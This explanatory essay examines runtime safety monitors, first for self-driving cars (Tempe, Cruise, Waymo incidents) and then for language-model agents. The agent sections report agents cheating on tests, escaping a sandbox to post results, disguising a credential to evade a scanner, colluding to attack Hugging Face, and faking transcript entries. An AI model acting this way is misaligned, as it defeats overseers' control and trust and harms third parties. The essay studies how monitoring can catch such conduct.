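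A car that brakes at a rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The front car therefore travels v_f²/(2·b_lead). The rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² during its response time, by which point its speed is v_r + a·ρ, and then needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) to stop. The safe distance is the difference between the two cars' totals:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_own) − v_f²/(2·b_lead)

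If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Comparing where the cars stop is enough because the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it starts braking, then needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

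When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. After the response time, it must brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Once stopped, it must not start again while the gap is unsafe.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is by induction. The car sets off with a safe gap, and it can't hit the car in front while the gap stays safe. At the first moment the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the proper response to work. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the car standing still until the gap is safe, and the argument then repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a version of this proof for travel along the road, carried out in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion. The study also derived monitors from the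 formal model to measure how well simulated cars agreed with it.

A collision penalty reveals unsafe following much later than this rule does. Suppose a driving network has learned to follow 20 metres behind other cars at 20 m/s. As long as traffic flows, its collision penalty stays at zero, possibly for months. Then the car in front brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower reacts after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the front car at about 11 m/s, 2.8 seconds after the front car starts braking. The penalty stays at zero until that collision. A safe-distance monitor would have raised an alarm when the gap fell below 40 metres, before the front car braked.

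The safe distance is a proxy for part of the training objective. It doesn't measure comfort or progress, so a parked car satisfies it, and so can a car driving to the wrong destination. The close follower earns a good reward while breaking the safe-distance rule, and a car hit from behind at a red light receives a collision penalty without having broken it. Breaking the rule also doesn't always lead to a crash. If the follower at 20 metres could brake as hard as the car in front, it would stop with 10 metres to spare.

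The distance is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it. In this table, each row changes one value in the worked example.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Values in the example | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Own braking only 3 m/s², as on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Response time 1.5 seconds | 73.4 m |

If the front car brakes harder than the rule assumes, the proof no longer holds. Assuming that the front car could stop instantly would remove this risk, but every car would then have to treat moving traffic as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would make normal traffic impossible, and they want regulators to choose the values that the rule assumes. That choice involves the usual trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms, although a false alarm here causes only some braking, not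 a halt.

### Tempe, 2018: braking withheld

The official accounts of the following cases do not attribute any of them to a wrong learned goal. The cases are still useful for testing the rest of Holtman's proposal: whether a signal was available, whether it came in time, and whether stopping would have been safe.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 45 mph (20 m/s), with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

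| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
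| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

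Uber told the NTSB that it had built in the one-second suppression because it was worried about false alarms causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision required very hard or very sudden braking, the software delayed braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. If the danger remained after the second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

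At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 22 metres from the point of collision. It would have needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², so it could no longer have stopped in time, but it could have hit her at a lower speed. The suppression reduced false alarms but used up nearly all the time that was left.

A monitor that scored collisions would have recorded nothing until the impact. With the values in the worked example, the RSS formula gives a minimum safe distance of about 65 metres from a stationary obstacle at this speed. The car came that close about three and a half seconds before impact, so the formula could in principle have flagged the danger then. But a checker that used Uber's predictions would not have applied the rule at that point, because the software didn't place the woman fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

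The car also had a more independent checker, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

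Braking hard would have been the right fallback here. Uber relied on the operator instead, and the car didn't alert her when it suppressed the braking. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. A person who almost never has to intervene will find it hard to stay ready, which is a problem for any monitor that hands control to people.

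Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as the software's limits allowed even when braking could only soften an impact. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

### Choosing where to stop

A self-driving car that can't continue should reach a minimal risk condition. In SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, this term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces crash risk when a vehicle cannot or should not complete its trip. Waymo classes its cars as Level 4. The NTSB explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 system has to manage failures and stop safely without relying on a driver to take over.

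The definition doesn't specify where the car should stop. Braking in the lane is quick and requires little information, but it may leave the car blocking traffic. Pulling over clears the lane, but it requires information about the car's surroundings that a fault may have compromised.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard and steered right but still struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. In a recall notice, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that the software had misread the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over out of traffic, when it should have stayed where it was. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and she suffered serious injuries.

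Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, in which the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the robotaxi had correctly tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact. It lost track of her afterwards. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that one camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track her. The software also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, where the car had little reason to move. Koopman (2024), a specialist in self-driving car safety, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs in the aftermath and that the company cut 24%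 of its workforce.

In this case, a collision score would have been available immediately, too late to prevent the first impact but early enough to prevent the dragging if the fallback had been to stop and stay still. The score indicates only that a collision has happened, not where the injured person is, so it can't help the car choose between staying and pulling over. A sensible rule would be for the car to stay put after any contact with a person, or any contact the software can't explain, until someone has checked.

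Staying put or braking suddenly can also be dangerous. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, Cruise acknowledged that unexpected braking might increase the risk of being rear-ended by a vehicle following closely. In an earlier notice to NHTSA, the company described a car that had stopped to avoid a predicted head-on collision with a speeding vehicle. Cruise said the car had to choose between two risks and picked the one less likely to lead to a serious crash. A monitor that halts a car makes a similar choice, but a low score contains no information about the traffic behind.

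#### The San Francisco power cut

Stopping may be safe for one car but unsafe when hundreds do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the number of Waymo cars in the city at about 1,000. Many of them stopped and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

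Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is making the safest choice. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

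Suppose remote workers can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars begin to send 60. The backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue. With the same staff, a fleet that sent 30 requests a minute would have almost no delay. Developers who rely on people as a fallback therefore have to plan for the worst hour rather than the average one.

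Ten false halts a day in a fleet of 1,000 might be tolerable if spread out, but a power cut affects many cars in the same streets at once. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult if the company's software and remote workers deal with each car separately. Axios noted that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency services in an earthquake or a fire.

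The training objective would probably have detected the problem quickly, since a stationary car receives no reward for progress. But halting, the natural response to a low score, would not have helped because these cars had already stopped. Fortune (2025) reported that self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure. Here, a better fallback was to keep driving cautiously, and Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. After the city asked people to stay off the roads, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves.

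### School buses and the value of a fleet

In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove past while the buses were still displaying their stop signals. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles. The software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. An August release changed how it predicted other road users' behavior, and it then sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus. When this happened, the software put clearing the way ahead of the requirement to stay stopped.

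In this case, a score would have been available early. The cars had recognised that they should yield to the school bus, so a monitor could have recorded each time they set off too soon, and none of these incidents led to a collision. Holtman's proposal is best suited to faults like this, where repeated minor incidents can serve as warnings before any serious harm. Passing a school bus would need its own limit, though, because in a weighted sum the reward for progress could offset the penalty.

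Waymo's own monitoring worked in roughly this way, but at the fleet level. It identified the first known event on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated an increased rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first event, the company decided to release a correction. It installed the correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing 18 days after the decision. Police or other authorities issued 12 citations connected with the fault, the last for an incident on 14 November.

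The delay was in the fallback, because the cars stayed in service while Waymo looked for the cause. Waymo could have kept them away from school routes at the relevant hours. It acted faster in April 2026, after an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that same day Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, before it had a permanent remedy. Restricting a fleet is a useful alternative to halting individual cars because it doesn't leave anyone stranded in traffic.

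Within a single trip, staying still was both the safe and the legal action, but the check had to happen before the car moved off. A monitor that reacted only after the car had begun to pass the bus could have stopped it alongside, where children might be crossing. Waymo's validation layer let these trajectories through, whatever it was checking at the time.

The correction did not end the incidents. Education Week (2026) describes one on 19 December, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, passed a bus as a child prepared to cross the street. On 12 January 2026, another Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus before any other vehicle did. It then sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The NTSB published these facts as preliminary findings in March. Koopman concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School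 Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem. In the January case, though, the car's first decision was right, and deferring to a person made the outcome worse.

Human drivers break this rule too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning, and Education Week cites an estimate of 42 million such violations a year in the US. But a software fault can affect every car that has the same release, whereas a person's mistake affects one car. The software fault is therefore more dangerous, but also much easier to detect, because the fleet's records can be combined.

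### Reporting duties and what the records leave out

A 2021 NHTSA order, Standing General Order 2021-01, requires US companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Companies must also file a recall report when they find a safety defect. These reports tell the regulator about vehicles in service, but they depend on crashes and known defects, not on a continuous measure of how well the cars drive. NHTSA opened an investigation into how carefully Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians after receiving two crash reports under the order. It also found two public reports of the cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

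Crash reports did not alert the regulator to Waymo vehicles driving around stopped school buses, because no crashes had occurred. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the inquiry, which the agency opened on 17 October. Waymo's monitoring had identified the first event 25 days earlier. If Waymo had been required to report serious traffic violations as well as crashes, the regulator would have had earlier warning.

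The records also leave out the crashes that a monitor prevented. Waymo says that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. Even if the figure is accurate, it reflects the sensors, the maps, the driving model, the choice of roads and the validation layer together, so it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. To find out, the company could record every trajectory that the layer blocked and simulate what would have happened otherwise, much as Volvo did after the Tempe crash. The results would depend on the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator accurate for one driving policy may be wrong for another, because other road users may react differently to each one.

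A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks when accidents are rare. A system with a probability p of a fatal accident in each hour still has about a 37% chance of having had none after 1/p hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at about one fatal accident per million hours. At 30 mph, Waymo's 200 million miles took roughly 6.7 million hours, and human drivers would have about seven fatal accidents in that time. This is enough for a rough comparison with people. Showing that a system is 1,000 times safer would take around 30 billion miles, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that those miles would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

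The records also don't show what goal a system has learned, if it has one. A car that drives past a school bus might have learned to value clear roads above the law. It might also have mispredicted the bus's movements, or its engineers might have ranked two rules in the wrong order. From outside, the incident would look the same in each case. Waymo could narrow down the cause because it had the software and knew which release had changed. An outside investigator with only the video and a low score would know that the car should have stayed where it was, but not why it moved.

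## Language-model agents in service

A language-model agent carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or operating a browser. Unlike a self-driving car, which can estimate its speed, its position and whether it has hit something, the agent has no comparable sensor for whether it has done what the user asked. Developers train the underlying model on several objectives in sequence, and only some of them can still give a score during deployment.

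### Which training signals survive

Early training scores the model on how well it predicts the next word of existing text. As with GPT-3, a monitor can't compute this score for text the model writes itself.

Later training often rewards the model for passing automatic tests. These work well for training problems because somebody has already solved them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, shows what such tests consist of. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers have already resolved in an open-source project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a solution must pass two groups of tests, which the model doesn't see:

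- tests that fail on the original code and pass once someone has resolved the issue;
- regression tests, which pass both before and after, and check that nothing else has broken.

A user who brings a new problem to an agent usually has only the regression tests. The tests that check the fix came from the programmers who resolved the issue, so for a new problem they don't exist until someone has solved it. A monitor could run the regression tests after every change and stop the agent when one fails. This would catch an agent that damages a working program, but an agent that did nothing would pass.

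Outside programming, there is often even less to check. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that many real tasks for computer-use agents have no checkable outcome.

The reward model is the training signal that remains most usable in deployment. It is a separate network that developers train to predict which responses people or other AI models would rate highly. It can score any output because it doesn't require a known correct answer.

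### Turning ratings into a gate

To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same request and record which one a rater prefers. In the usual method, the network gives each response a number r, and training adjusts the network until the numbers predict the preferences according to

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives an 88% probability that a rater prefers A. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with a high r.

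The same network could check an agent's actions in use:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder.
2. The monitor gives the reward model the user's request, the record of the work so far and the proposed action.
3. The reward model returns a score.
4. If the score is too low, the monitor holds the action back and asks the user.

An agent's command is only text until a computer runs it, so this gate avoids the delay in Holtman's original proposal. But the score is a prediction, like a critic's, because the reward model receives the command and not its results.

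A single threshold for all requests has little basis in the training data, because the ratings determine only the differences between the scores of responses to the same request. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same 88% as scores of 3 and 1, so a reward model could add 100 to the score of every response to one request and fit the ratings equally well. Comparing the proposed action with a standard alternative, such as asking for permission, would be sounder. If deleting the folder scores 1.2 and asking first scores 2.5, the formula gives a 21% probability that a rater would prefer the deletion, and the monitor would hold it back.

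Several works describe what developers do with reward models after training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), for example, mentions choosing between responses, filtering them and, increasingly, controlling agents. The measurements below come from finished responses and runs, so they are only indirect evidence about a gate of this kind.

### Unfamiliar requests and long runs

A reward model is trained on one collection of ratings, but users' requests may look very different from those in the collection. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test the model. Testing on new examples from the same collection shows whether the model has learned that collection's preferences. Using the model as a monitor requires knowing whether its scores stay useful when the requests and the style of the responses change, which only testing on other collections can show.

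*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on newly collected prompts from people, and the models scored about 20 points lower on average than on an older, widely used benchmark. Part of the drop is probably due to harder questions, since the researchers designed the benchmark to be challenging. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) has more direct evidence. Altering the responses in four ways made reward models pick the better one less often, and adding a small number of such cases to the training data reduced the effect. *RMGAP* (2026), which tests 24 reward models on requests from users with different preferences, still describes their generalization as largely unexplored.

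Agents are harder to score than single answers. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,171 pairs of runs by agents that use software tools and tested how often evaluators picked the better run in each pair. Guessing would be right half the time. The best evaluator, a general language model acting as a judge, averaged 69.96% accuracy across the categories. The best reward model that gives a single number reached 69.21%.

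These reward models did worst in the cases that matter most for safety monitoring. They were right 49% to 59% of the time on pairs that tested whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, while the language model GPT-5 was right 84.8% of the time. That category had only 51 pairs, so the figures are rough. Several evaluators did worse than guessing on runs longer than 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers chose pairs whose members are difficult to tell apart, so a blatantly harmful action might be easier to recognise.

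Some of the errors that Wang and colleagues describe would be serious in a monitor. Judges often missed a safety violation at the end of a run if many helpful steps came before it, much as a long good record delays an alarm based on a running sum. They also tended to reward agents for using tools unnecessarily and for repeating failed commands to no effect, so an agent stuck in a loop could keep a respectable score.

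Sun and colleagues tested 27 AI models as judges of 1,019 runs in which agents operated a computer or a phone. Three people labelled each run, and senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The AI judge read the agent's account of its thoughts and actions, looked at the last five screenshots, and decided whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of a subset of 284 hard ones. About 70% of the hard runs had failed, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have done about as well on them.

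Even the best judge would raise many false alarms. It recognised 88.9% of failed runs and 91.1% of successful ones. If an agent failed in 50 out of 1,000 runs, the judge would catch about 44 of the failures but also reject about 85 of the 950 successes, so roughly two alarms in three would be false. The benchmark measures whether the agent completed its task, and an agent can fail without doing any harm.

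Across all 27 judges, mistaken acceptances outnumbered mistaken rejections by three to one. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account. Removing it changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas altering the screenshots changed only 5% to 7%. A judge is therefore likely to accept a failed run that ends with a confident claim of success. Combining judges helped little because they made the same mistakes, and a majority vote of the best three gained only about one percentage point.

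Cost limits how often a monitor could use the best judge. Judging the full set cost about $100, or 10 cents a run. A single verdict at the end of a run is cheap, but the harm may already have happened by then. A verdict after each of 100 steps might cost up to $10 per run.

### A wrong objective keeps the alarm silent

Better reward models would reduce these errors, but the monitor would still miss outer misalignment, such as the cleaning robot earning points for dust from flower pots. Training makes such unwanted behaviour more common because it reinforces whatever earns a high score.

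*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, scoring its answers against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. It also measured the model's performance with an independent score. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2%. The independent score had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

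A monitor that used the rubrics would have recorded steady improvement. Developers who set the alarm threshold from scores at the end of training would also be relying on inflated scores, so a plainer and better answer might trigger the alarm. The independent score would have shown the decline, which is another reason to keep some measures out of training.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the pattern as a distribution shift caused by training. People rate responses from an early version of the model. As training continues, the model produces more responses of kinds that were rare in the rated set, such as needlessly long answers, and the ratings provide little information for scoring them.

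Automatic tests have the same weakness. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how the evaluators counted these attempts:

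| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take people about a day, so 270 hours is far beyond what the tests can measure.

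The spread still shows that a monitor using only the test results would count each successful cheat as good work, as in the last row of the table. To get the figure in the first row, the evaluators had to detect the cheating separately, using a rule about which methods the task allowed. The tests were the evaluators' own, not OpenAI's training objective, so they don't show whether training had rewarded cheating. A monitor that used similar tests would miss the cheating either way.

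A model can also pass a test because it remembers the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter whose name the description didn't give, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the name from the software's release notes. A high score achieved this way is poor evidence of how the model will do on a new problem, though remembering the answer isn't necessarily misbehaviour.

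### Correct work that fails the test

Tests can also reject correct work, and a monitor based on them would then stop an agent that had done its job. OpenAI audited the 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. These make up at least 16% of the benchmark, even though people had checked every problem before adding it.

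In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail immediately. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the original programmers had fixed at the same time.

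OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but an audit led it to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Many have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. Human reviewers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated review put the figure at 4.1%. A monitor that used these tests would therefore halt the agent wrongly on some tasks and miss bad work on others, and adjusting a single threshold can't correct both errors.

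Both audits looked at benchmarks that OpenAI used to compare models. The tests in OpenAI's training data might be better or worse, but a user's tests have probably been checked far less than those benchmarks.

### What deployed monitors check

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in ways that earlier tests had not covered, and OpenAI paused access.

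In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only on Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results on GitHub. The results were good, and several later record-setting entries cited them. A monitor that scored the agent by the benchmark would have given it a high score, because the misbehaviour had nothing to do with the quality of the result.

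In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to avoid detection. OpenAI concluded that each step of a long task can look acceptable even if the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI restored limited access with a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. This fallback is close to Holtman's idea, but the trigger is a separate rule about permitted actions. OpenAI doesn't describe the monitor as computing the training objective. The rule and the objective may overlap, because OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.

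A rule of this kind can detect an agent that does its task well by forbidden means, which a score monitor would miss. However, like a shield, it covers only the constraints someone has stated, so it would not detect an agent that obeys them all while doing useless work.

#### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows how far agents may go to influence a score. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when many of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

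The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

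A monitor that read each agent's score would have been little help. Agents normally score low on impossible tasks, so a low score can't distinguish an agent that gives up honestly from one that is breaking into another company. If the agents had fooled the scorer, their scores would have looked like successes. Some agents also took risks likely to make them fail their own tasks in order to gather information for the others, so their individual scores didn't reflect what they were helping to do.

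A rule against contact between agents would have given much earlier warning. The first message was posted on the board on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before hundreds of agents turned to the attack on 11 July. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it doesn't show whether any monitor was checking for such contact.

The agents also interfered with the records that a monitor would read. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. But an agent could tamper with the transcript a monitor relies on, which is another reason to keep the monitor's inputs where the agent can't change them.

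### What the companies' reports can establish

OpenAI's account is good evidence that these failures occurred and that a monitor can interrupt a long session. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the monitor is. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end, and its severity was low partly because the command happened to time out before it could run.

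The account gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. The replay couldn't have measured false halts in ordinary work, because every situation in it came from a case of misbehaviour. OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that the company has been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI also says it observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions, which OpenAI doesn't give. For example, after 300 independent sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per session, at 95% confidence. Any incident the monitor missed also might not have been counted.

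Outside evaluations help, but the company still controls much of the access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood this review to be about confidential information and didn't change its conclusions because of it. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

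For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the period that the researchers could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the removals they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model involved. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the agents had learned the wrong goal (inner misalignment) or were pursuing high scores as training had taught them to (outer misalignment).

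The evidence about motives is also limited. It comes from the agents' written reasoning, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The investigators found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address its causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

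Fewer reported incidents would not necessarily mean safer models. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was fairly overt and that OpenAI's monitoring had detected relevant incidents, because this suggested that the company would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less visibly, since they could have learned to evade the monitoring. It argues that tests before release can't determine whether such models are safer or better at avoiding detection, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.
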